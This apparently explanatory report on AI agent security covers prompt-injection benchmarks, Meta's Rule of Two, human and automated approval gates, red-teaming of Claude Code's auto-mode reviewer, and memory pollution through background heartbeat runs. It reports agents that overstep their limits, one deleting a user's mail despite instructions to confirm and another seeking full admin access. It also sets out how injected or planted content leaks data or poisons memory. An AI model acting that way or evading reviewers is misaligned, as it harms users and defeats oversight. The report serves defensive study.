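In the Aim Labs attack, Copilot was read-only in Gartner's sense, so Gartner would put it at level 1 or 2. The employee had only asked it a question. A company that focused its security reviews on agents with write access would have examined Copilot last.

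### A test of blocking writes

Confidentiality can also fail earlier, when an agent reads something it is not authorized to read. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents that help run computer networks. In each scenario, an operator gives the agent a legitimate task and a document, such as a support ticket or a log, and the agent chooses one tool call. Of the six mock tools, three read routine data, one opens an incident ticket, one reads the network's internal map, and one changes a device's configuration.

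Of the 130 scenarios, 40 are harmless and 80 have a malicious instruction in the document. Half of these attacks are blunt ("ignore policy"), and half are plausible, such as a fake approval from a manager. The other ten scenarios involve a configuration change that the company has approved, so a defence that blocks everything will do badly on them. Each of three small open models ran every scenario, which gives 240 attack runs for each defence.

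| Defence | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Unsafe actions, attacks seeking the network map | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 12 of 12 | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 11 of 12 | 30 of 30 |
| Configuration tool always blocked | 5.0% | 12 of 12 | 0 of 30 |
| Policy on both changes and sensitive reads | 0% | 0 of 12 | 30 of 30 |

Blocking the configuration tool makes the agent close to read-only, meaning that it has no tools that change outside systems, though it can still open tickets. The block stopped every unsafe change, along with every change the company wanted. It did not stop any of the unsafe reads, which make up all of the remaining 5%.

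The successful policy ran as ordinary code between the model and the tools. It allowed a configuration change only if the company's records showed approval for that tool, device and patch, within the current maintenance window and under a change request number. A fake approval in a ticket made no difference because the policy never read the ticket. In a separate check, Shayoni and colleagues gave it 10 valid approval records and 90 with something wrong, such as an expired window. It allowed all 10 valid ones and no others. They assume the attacker cannot alter the records and say the policy would fail otherwise.

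Zero unsafe actions in 240 runs gives an upper 95% confidence bound of 1.58% on the true rate. The evidence about reads alone is much weaker, because it comes from only 12 runs across four scenarios. With zero failures in n runs, the paper's formula for the bound reduces to z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96, so 12 runs give a bound of about 24%. The policy is deterministic code, so its rules are a better reason to trust it than its test results, but the paper explains the rule for changes in far more detail than the rule for reads.

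The headline measure is the share of completed runs in which the tool call that finally executed was unsafe. Reading the network map counts as unsafe by itself, even though no data reaches an attacker in this benchmark. The twelve reads are therefore failures of authorisation, and they would become leaks only if something else sent the map out. Each run also ends after a single call, so the benchmark cannot test whether an agent misbehaves after reading a poisoned page.

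The models have seven or eight billion parameters and are far weaker than the ones companies deploy today, so the 82.5% figure is a poor guide to current agents. The result for the blocked configuration tool should generalise better, because blocking one tool can't stop a model, weak or strong, from misusing another.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

EchoLeak depended on Copilot having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. He has little faith in products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He advises removing one of the three, and has since written that the outbound channel is generally the easiest to cut.

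The trifecta is only about theft. A hidden command to delete the inbox needs no outbound channel, and it doesn't need private data either. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to cover such cases. It borrows its name from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a policy for browser code that handles untrustworthy input. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

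- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. Meta's fallback is supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta assumes that a hostile input may well take over the model, and there was good evidence for this at the time. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses Meta's rule alongside a paper by fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

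### Each pair for the mail assistant

The assistant could keep its inbox access and send tool (B and C) but read only mail from trusted senders, such as the close friends Meta suggests. This would keep commands hidden in strangers' emails from entering the prompt directly, but a friend who forwards an infected newsletter would still bring its command in. The developer must also define "trusted" in a way that software can check, so the mail server has to authenticate senders. The restriction also makes the assistant much less useful, because it is supposed to answer whatever is urgent but would ignore a new customer.

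Suppose instead that the agent reads strangers' mail and can send, but has no private data (A and C). This is an odd design for a personal assistant, because the inbox is private data. It might suit an enquiries address, where the agent sees one incoming message at a time and no archive. The agent would have little to leak, but an attacker could still make it send phishing emails in the company's name.

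The remaining option is to read everything and give up free communication (A and B), as the digest does. Meta would also accept an assistant that sends only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Limiting the recipients resembles the guarantee in which the mail server rejects any address not on a list. Even with a trusted recipient, the developer has to consider what happens when that person opens the message. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and Willison reports that those messages could contain external images, so data leaked when the user opened one.

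An agent can also change pairs partway through a session. In Meta's example, it begins by browsing the internet without private data, then permanently gives up communication before it opens internal systems. An injected command may still be in the prompt, but it can no longer make the agent send anything out. The order matters because an agent that opened the internal systems first would already hold their contents when it browsed the web.

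### Is the severity "deterministically reduced"?

Meta writes that when developers follow the rule, "the severity of security risks is deterministically reduced". Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, but he soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair "safe". He pointed out that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm without any private data. He added that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

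Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that property B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B, such as one running in a sandbox, can write and communicate freely, but "not with any systems that matter". Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent but harder to apply. If misuse of the enquiries address would embarrass the company, the address is a sensitive system, and its agent had all three properties from the start. A developer therefore can't identify property B from a list of tools alone, and has to judge what an attacker could do with each one. Two developers could judge differently and both believe they had followed the rule.

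The word "deterministically" is accurate for some designs. A digest with no send or fetch tool, shown in a display that loads nothing from outside, has a full guarantee because the harness and the display enforce it. The result is not deterministic when a developer satisfies the rule by asking a person to approve each message, and Meta itself mentions users who confirm a warning blindly.

The remaining risk may also be severe. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, but the digest could give a false account number for a supplier, and the user could then send money to it. The agent would still have followed the rule, because it changed nothing and sent nothing.

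The rule also leaves gaps between sessions, because it applies to one session at a time. In a commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own memory. If it doesn't, an attack can span two sessions. On Monday the assistant reads strangers' mail but can't send any, and an attacker gets it to save a note about where invoices should go. On Tuesday it reads only trusted mail, can send, and consults the note. The attack succeeds even though each session has only two of the properties. The developer can prevent this by treating the memory as untrusted input.

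The same thing can happen between agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a known problem on Android phones, where one app that can read Gmail credentials passes them to another that has internet access. Neither app could have leaked the credentials alone. A developer who checks the Rule of Two separately for each agent would miss this kind of leak.

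Splitting the work can also help, if very little passes between the parts. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The agent never reads a report. A small program fetches the report's page and gives it to a second, temporary model that has no project files and no network access. The program asks that model one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a particular component, and converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Even if a malicious page takes over the temporary model completely, it can only change which of the three words comes back.

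The mail assistant could use the same design to check whether a message requests a meeting, but not to write the digest, because a summary needs more than three possible answers. A wrong answer can still matter if the assistant acts on it.

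## What does approving each action guarantee?

Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent keep all three risky properties if a person supervises it, and Gartner's level 3 and AWS's Scope 2 also depend on a person's approval. The mail assistant that asks before sending is an agent of this kind. It has an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Its developer can make this claim:

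If nobody can alter or bypass the gate, the assistant can send a message only after the user presses the button for that message.

The harness runs a gated action only after the user presses the approve button, whatever the model does. The user also wants authorisation to hold, meaning that the assistant sends nothing outside the task they gave it. The button secures that only if every consequential action passes through the gate, the reviewer sees what will really run, and the reviewer pays enough attention to refuse what shouldn't. An engineer can inspect the gate's coverage and display, but can only measure how often the reviewer's attention fails.

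Even a perfect gate would leave instruction integrity open, because the model may still obey a hidden command while it writes the draft.

### Actions that never reach the gate

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told her agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An instruction like hers does not guarantee that the agent will get approval before it acts, because nothing forces the model to wait.

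Products that enforce approval deliberately exempt some actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask its user before running a command or, in auto mode, send the request to an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions skip that reviewer. Reading and searching files never needs review because those tools can't change anything. Edits inside the project folder also skip review because the user can check and reverse them later with version control (software that keeps a history of changes). The reviewer handles shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web fetches, and changes outside the project.

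Both exemptions can let unsafe actions through unreviewed. If an agent opens a file it shouldn't read, it exceeds its authorisation without a reviewer checking the action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's intent was clear but the exact target or scale of the action was not. Among 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed a significantly higher share of the dangerous ones than Anthropic had reported, partly because file edits never reached the reviewer.

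Users widen these gaps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% had rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. About 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In those sessions, the developer's claim about the gate fails at its first assumption because the user has bypassed the gate.

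Experience seems to make users more willing to skip approvals. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give the agent more autonomy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving actions to watching the agent work. Watching can work when the agent spends an hour writing a program, but it is less useful for an email, which is sent too quickly to interrupt.

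*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of harm. User review contributed to 105 of them, and 80 reports involved users who had let actions run without prompting.

The approval settings also need protection, because programmers often open projects written by strangers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file cannot turn on auto mode, and if it tries to switch off all checks, the session starts with manual approval instead.

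### What the reviewer sees

Many confirmation prompts take their wording from the model or from labels on a web page, and an attacker may influence both. A person who approves "Save draft" could then be approving a bank transfer. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a confirmation for browser agents that avoids this. The software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit, and displays them in the browser's own interface, which the page cannot alter. Just before the browser submits the form, the software checks that the recipient and amount still match what the user approved.

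The software also compares those details with the user's original request. It marks the action as elevated risk if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or asked only for information.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios: 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks. The main results come from 293 runs on five models, though two models account for 248 of those runs.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
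|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Ordinary, worded from the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| The card, without marking page text as untrusted for the model | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

A short script stood in for the human reviewer. Under the ordinary confirmation, it refused an action only if the description named something alarming that the task didn't call for. Under the card, it refused everything that the software had marked as elevated risk. The 0% therefore means that the software's flags and final check caught every attack in these runs, provided the reviewer always obeys a flag. The runs didn't measure how often a person would obey one.

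Irshad and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a study with real users. They also argue that the ordinary confirmation and the card differ only in the evidence shown, but the script follows a different rule in each case. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the warning rather than the accurate description. Testing a script that read the true recipient but ignored the flag would help separate the two effects.

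The sample is also small. If the runs were spread evenly, the card was tested against about 40 attacks, and the formula Shayoni and colleagues use for zero failures would put the upper 95% bound on the failure rate near 9%.

The 72% figure is more useful because this reviewer never got tired or bored. The reviewer still let most attacks through because the prompt described a harmless action, so telling people to be more careful would not fix a misleading prompt.

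The card appears only when the agent is about to submit something. The agent can open a page without confirmation, so it could still leak data through the address it requests. Irshad and colleagues list this among the problems the card does not solve.

The mail assistant can meet this condition easily. Its harness already holds the recipients, text and attachments that it will pass to the mail server, and it can display those instead of the model's summary. The condition is harder to meet for shell commands. A prompt may quote a command exactly and still reveal little about its effects, because the command can start a program that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a command that runs a project's setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts figured in 31 of the paper's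 reports. They are also the most common kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

### How closely people read

To measure attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

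Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring the person's approval as well would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

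Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as prompts pile up, is the usual explanation for why people approve dangerous commands, but it can be only a partial one. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they approved about five in six even while they were still fresh.

People may do better in their own work, since the testers were in a test environment and had no code or customers of their own to lose. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, because it published the results in the same article that announced auto mode as the default.

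Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion less strongly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but that figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness because nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users' response to plans is more suggestive, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for whole tasks. They may often do so for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the design, but they have evidently read the plan. However, approving a plan doesn't control the later actions unless the harness checks each one against the plan.

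Programmers vary in how carefully they say they review permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so they might review the most important requests better than they review requests on average. The results from Anthropic's testers, who faced commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, give little support for this.

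A study by Yan found a much higher catch rate. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

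The prompts probably explain part of the difference. Yan described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, and participants saw 18 prompts, while a programmer might see hundreds. But the actions were also milder, and some approvals may have been genuine consent. Nearly nine in ten participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only a fifth allowed a public post about the trip. If someone wants the call and presses "allow", the assistant is arguably acting within its authority from then on.

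Two other groups in the same study complicate the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. In one, participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, saw 10.9 prompts on average, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them. People who had to judge all 18 actions approved 40.3%. (Yan treats this comparison cautiously, because the participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw.)

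In the other group, a model handled the routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It always referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants approved 46% of them.

### Handing approval to a model

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. So many users' agents no longer wait for a person's approval unless something goes wrong. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

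The automated reviewer is a language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and it removes tool results because injected text arrives in them. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass examines only what the first one flagged.

Requiring approval for each action can catch actions that go beyond what the user authorised. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the reviewer blocked Claude when it tried to create a role with full administrative control.

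In Anthropic's tests, the original version of the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the 95% interval for the last rate is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to clean up some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history. People make this mistake too, and no way of displaying the command would prevent it, because the mistake is about what the user meant.

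Anthropic's later article covers production sessions that the company's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so extra harmless flags in auto mode would lower its share without preventing any harm. Still, the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

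Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes this as a pilot to develop a method for testing such monitors. Apollo gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across both seen and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

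Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, measured prompt injection on whole products. Anthropic commissioned the test but did not see its 72 scenarios. The testers ran each scenario ten times per configuration.

| Product and model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
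| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The zero is impressive for the product but gives little information about the reviewer. Without the reviewer, an average success rate of 0.09% over three models would be two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Codex better shows what automated review can contribute, because its reviewer cut successful attacks from 137 in 720 attempts to 42.

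The comparison between the two companies needs some care. The testers optimised the attacks against an older Claude model that is not in the table. They used their own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but objects that a reviewer with an 89% catch rate still misses 11% of dangerous commands. If misses were independent, that reviewer would stop all ten out of ten dangerous commands only 31% of the time (0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31). He asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results and says he would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach.

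Less than three weeks later, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. The 720 attempts either included nothing like it or failed by chance, so the measured success rate of zero applies only to that collection of attacks.

### Why did the same reviewer block only 3.9%?

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested several approval systems on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of them, which seems to directly contradict Anthropic's 89%.

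The tasks explain most of the gap. Anthropic's testers and reviewer faced commands whose text was clearly dangerous. In the tasks from Wu and colleagues, the command is what the user asked for and the harm is inside the tool it starts. Each dangerous task also has a safe twin, with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. If x is everything the reviewer receives, and x is the same in both versions, then

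P(block | dangerous tool) = P(block | safe tool)

however clever the reviewer is. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins as well, exactly as this predicts.

Auto mode can judge a hidden program if the agent wrote it earlier in the session, because the reviewer receives the agent's actions, including the program's text. Here the tool was already in the project. Anthropic removes tool results to keep injected text from manipulating the reviewer, so even if the agent opened the tool, the reviewer would not receive its contents and could not tell these twins apart.

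Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code with Anthropic's rules and reviewing instructions, but they replaced the reviewer's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. The 3.9% therefore does not measure the product that Anthropic ships. A weak substitute model can't be the main cause of that result, though, because the same model did far better when it had more information.

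Wu and colleagues supplied that information with a system called Caper. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network disconnected, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason for the refusal.

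| Reviewer, all using GPT-5.6 Luna | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer with the conversation but no report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with another model call predicting the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Harm in the auto mode row is well below 96%, presumably because the agent did not always run the tool. Without the report, a stricter reviewer prevented much of the harm, but it also refused most of the harmless commands. Users who got that many false alarms would probably switch the checks off again.

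The gap was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where the danger was not always hidden in a tool. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, the best of the six existing systems, and in 6.7% with Caper. This broader set is the fairer comparison because Wu and colleagues built the first set around the weakness that Caper addresses.

A person might not have done better than auto mode on the twins. Someone who saw only the command would be in the same position as the reviewer. They would have to read the tool's code to do better, and even that might not help if the tool were a compiled program.

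A tool could behave well during Caper's trial and badly later, and an attacker could plant text in the report for the reviewer to read. Wu and colleagues tested neither possibility. Caper also needs actions that software can undo. Restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email, so Caper blocks the network during the trial. This limit matters less for the mail assistant, because a message's recipients, text and attachments show most of what it will do.

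### Does removing the person lower security?

Under most of the level schemes, the mail assistant moves to a higher level when its developer removes the confirm button, and Gartner and AWS recommend more protection at the higher level. Their recommendation makes sense if the person who used the button was preventing harm.

When a coding agent asks for approval constantly, the evidence suggests that the person often prevents very little. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer would have stopped far more. Replacing the testers with it would have made the agent both more autonomous and safer against those commands. Removing the person therefore doesn't always reduce security, at least when something else takes over the reviewing.

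People can still be useful reviewers. Yan's participants blocked more than half of the overreaching actions when the prompts were few and clear. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". The mail assistant's button is probably worth keeping too, because a user who sends five replies a day, and sees each one in full with its real recipient, has a reasonable chance of noticing a salary letter addressed to a stranger. If the same user had to approve every search and every opened message, they would soon stop checking.

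The level schemes also don't distinguish between replacing human approval with automated checks and removing checks altogether. Gartner's definition would put Claude Code at level 4 both in auto mode and with every check switched off, because it acts without asking a person in either case. The difference in security can be large. In the Trajectory Labs test of Codex, the same model let through more than three times as many attacks with full access as it did with an automated reviewer.

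## What changes when an agent runs without being asked?

Claude Code and Codex can work without approval, but in the tests above a person had always given them a task. The morning digest starts without anyone asking for it.

A user-triggered agent acts only in response to a request a person has just made. A standing agent stays active and starts work on a schedule or in response to events. Letting an agent start work without a request can weaken its security even if its model, tools and approval rules stay the same.

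### Who starts the work, what the agent remembers, and who sees it

A developer can choose separately whether an agent starts on its own, whether it keeps a full memory and whether it runs in the background. People tend to picture a standing agent as doing all three.

| Version of the mail assistant | Who starts a run | Memory between runs | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on request, keeps nothing | User | No | The run as it happens |
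| Answers on request, remembers contacts and preferences | User | Yes | The run as it happens |
| Morning digest | Clock | No | The result |
| Half-hourly inbox check that keeps notes | Clock | Yes | Nothing, unless a message looks urgent |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent by its memory. An agent that runs once a day counts if its actions depend on what it kept from earlier runs, while one that runs continuously but wipes everything between requests does not. By this definition, the second version in the table is always-on even though it waits to be asked, and the digest is not always-on even though it is a standing agent.

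The last column matters because users can correct only what they see. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) that an agent answering a live message can describe its progress, ask questions and request confirmation. In a scheduled run, the software determines whether the user receives any message.

Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, propose three preferences that a user should be able to set for an agent that might outlast its task:

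- Post-task presence: the agent must leave when the task is done, taking its access and scheduled jobs with it.
- Initiation: the agent may stay, but it may not start anything unless the user invokes it.
- Scope expansion: the agent may stay and start work, but it may not enter new applications or acquire new access.

A user who refuses post-task presence thereby refuses the other two as well, and one who refuses initiation also refuses scope expansion.

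In October 2026 Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 companies for related controls. Of the products to which each control applied, 21 of 28 documented a way to limit which apps, sites, files or networks an agent could reach, 14 of 25 documented a way for users to pause or delete scheduled tasks, and 11 of 28 documented a way for users to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state. The audit did not test whether these controls work. Some of the controls are also weaker than the preferences, since deleting one scheduled task doesn't stop an agent from starting another.

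### What the request was doing

When a user has just made a request, every check can compare the agent's actions with that request. If the user asks the mail assistant to answer whatever is urgent from this morning, a reviewer can see that a message to an unknown bank doesn't fit. The Verifiable Action Card and Anthropic's automated reviewer both rely on the user's words in this way. When a standing assistant runs without being asked, its latest instruction might be "keep on top of my inbox", given months earlier. Almost any action involving email fits that instruction, so authorisation is the property that weakens most.

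The old instruction may also be out of date. Suppose the user told the assistant in March to forward every supplier's invoice to their accountant, then changed accountants in June. In July the assistant sends an invoice to the old accountant. There was no attacker, the instruction was genuine, and the address was on the approved list, yet the assistant has exceeded its authority and disclosed private data. If it had needed a fresh request, the user would have named the new accountant.

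Ding and colleagues treat a trigger as a stored commitment to act when a condition is met, and argue that the agent needs current authority each time that happens. Access tokens raise the same problem when they still work after the consent behind them has ended. Research on this is limited. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with what permits a stored item to influence an action. The few benchmarks for triggers test whether an agent remembers to act, but not whether it is still allowed to.

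An agent's authority can grow as well as expire. Kochar and colleagues describe a productivity assistant whose user agrees to file access and web search. Six months later, an update adds one tool that sends email and another that tracks the user's behaviour. Without a further check, the assistant can call both immediately, as if the original consent had covered them.

When an agent runs without being asked, there is no requester to witness what it does. The approval studies suggest that a witness is a weak defence against a bad action, but someone who asked for a summary will probably notice if the assistant sends three messages instead, and may still have time to change a password or warn the recipients. Without a witness, recoverability weakens because nobody starts repairing the damage until its effects show up elsewhere. If an action needs approval and nobody is awake, the agent also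 has to wait, give up or go ahead anyway, and Kochar and colleagues say it should decline.

Finally, a session started by a request usually ends. When the user closes it, the harness can discard whatever the assistant read. In a session that stays open, yesterday's salary letter is still in the prompt when today's spam arrives, which puts confidentiality at risk. There is also more time for a false statement to be saved to memory, which threatens state integrity. Meta's Rule of Two becomes much harder to satisfy when one session lasts for weeks.

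### From background reading to lasting memory

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this last problem on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that connects to mail, messaging and other services. A timer called the heartbeat regularly wakes the agent to work through a list of background tasks, by default in the same session as the user's conversation. If the agent finds nothing worth reporting, it gives a fixed all-clear reply, which the software hides from the user. The material the agent read can still stay in the session.

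A false claim can spread in stages. The agent reads it during a heartbeat, so the claim enters the shared session. Later, the user asks the agent to save anything important, and the agent copies the claim into its lasting notes. In a new session, the user asks a related question and the agent answers from those notes. By then, there may be no sign that the claim came from a stranger.

The experiments took place on a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so that no real user's agent would read the false posts. Of the nine posts, three recommended software versions with known security holes, three promoted the riskier of two invented financial services, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. Five agents read them, all running Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities written into their configuration.

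In the first experiment, the user asked the question right after the heartbeat, in the same session. The posts misled agents most when a moderator seemed to have written them and every comment agreed. Under those conditions, the "bold" agent gave the misleading answer 61% of the time and the "skeptical" one 17%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, which helps attackers because opening several accounts is easier than becoming a moderator. Access to web search did not change the bold agent's overall rate of misleading answers.

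The second experiment added unrelated tasks, a request to save, and a new session before the question. The third also hid the false post among 19 harmless ones.

| User's request to save | Claim saved, single post | Misled later, no web search | Misled later, with web search | Claim saved, 1 post in 20 | Misled later, 1 post in 20, no web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
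| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the session and update the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The highest rates, 91% and 76%, come from conditions that favour the attacker: the heartbeat sent the agent to one particular post, the comments all endorsed that post, and the user asked for a thorough save. The last column is closer to ordinary use. Its percentages are consistent with 45 runs per row (five agents and nine posts), so 17.8% would be 8 runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31%.

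The first row is a control. Without a request to save, no claim reached the notes and no agent was misled in the new session, so the saved notes seem to have caused the wrong answers. The experiments have no equivalent control for the heartbeat itself. All of them used background reading, so the results don't show how much safer a user would be asking the agent to read the same posts and watching it do so.

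None of the posts contained an instruction, so a filter that looks for injected commands would have found nothing. Of the five properties, instruction integrity held and state integrity failed. The general problem extends beyond small models. In their other paper, the same researchers planted false memories in agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a single email and succeeding in most test cases. Those emails did contain instructions, written by a model the researchers had trained for the task.

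Zhang and colleagues tested the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. On 16 February, an entry in the project's issue tracker proposed removing heartbeat runs from the session's record when they end in the all-clear, and a later update made this change. If the update deletes everything the agent read in those runs, it should block a false post that never prompts an alert, but it would not cover runs that end with a message to the user. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat their tests on the updated version, and they maintain that the risk will persist as long as background reading and conversation share a session.

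### How exposure adds up

A standing agent may also run far more often than a user would ask it to. If each run has a chance p of being compromised, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

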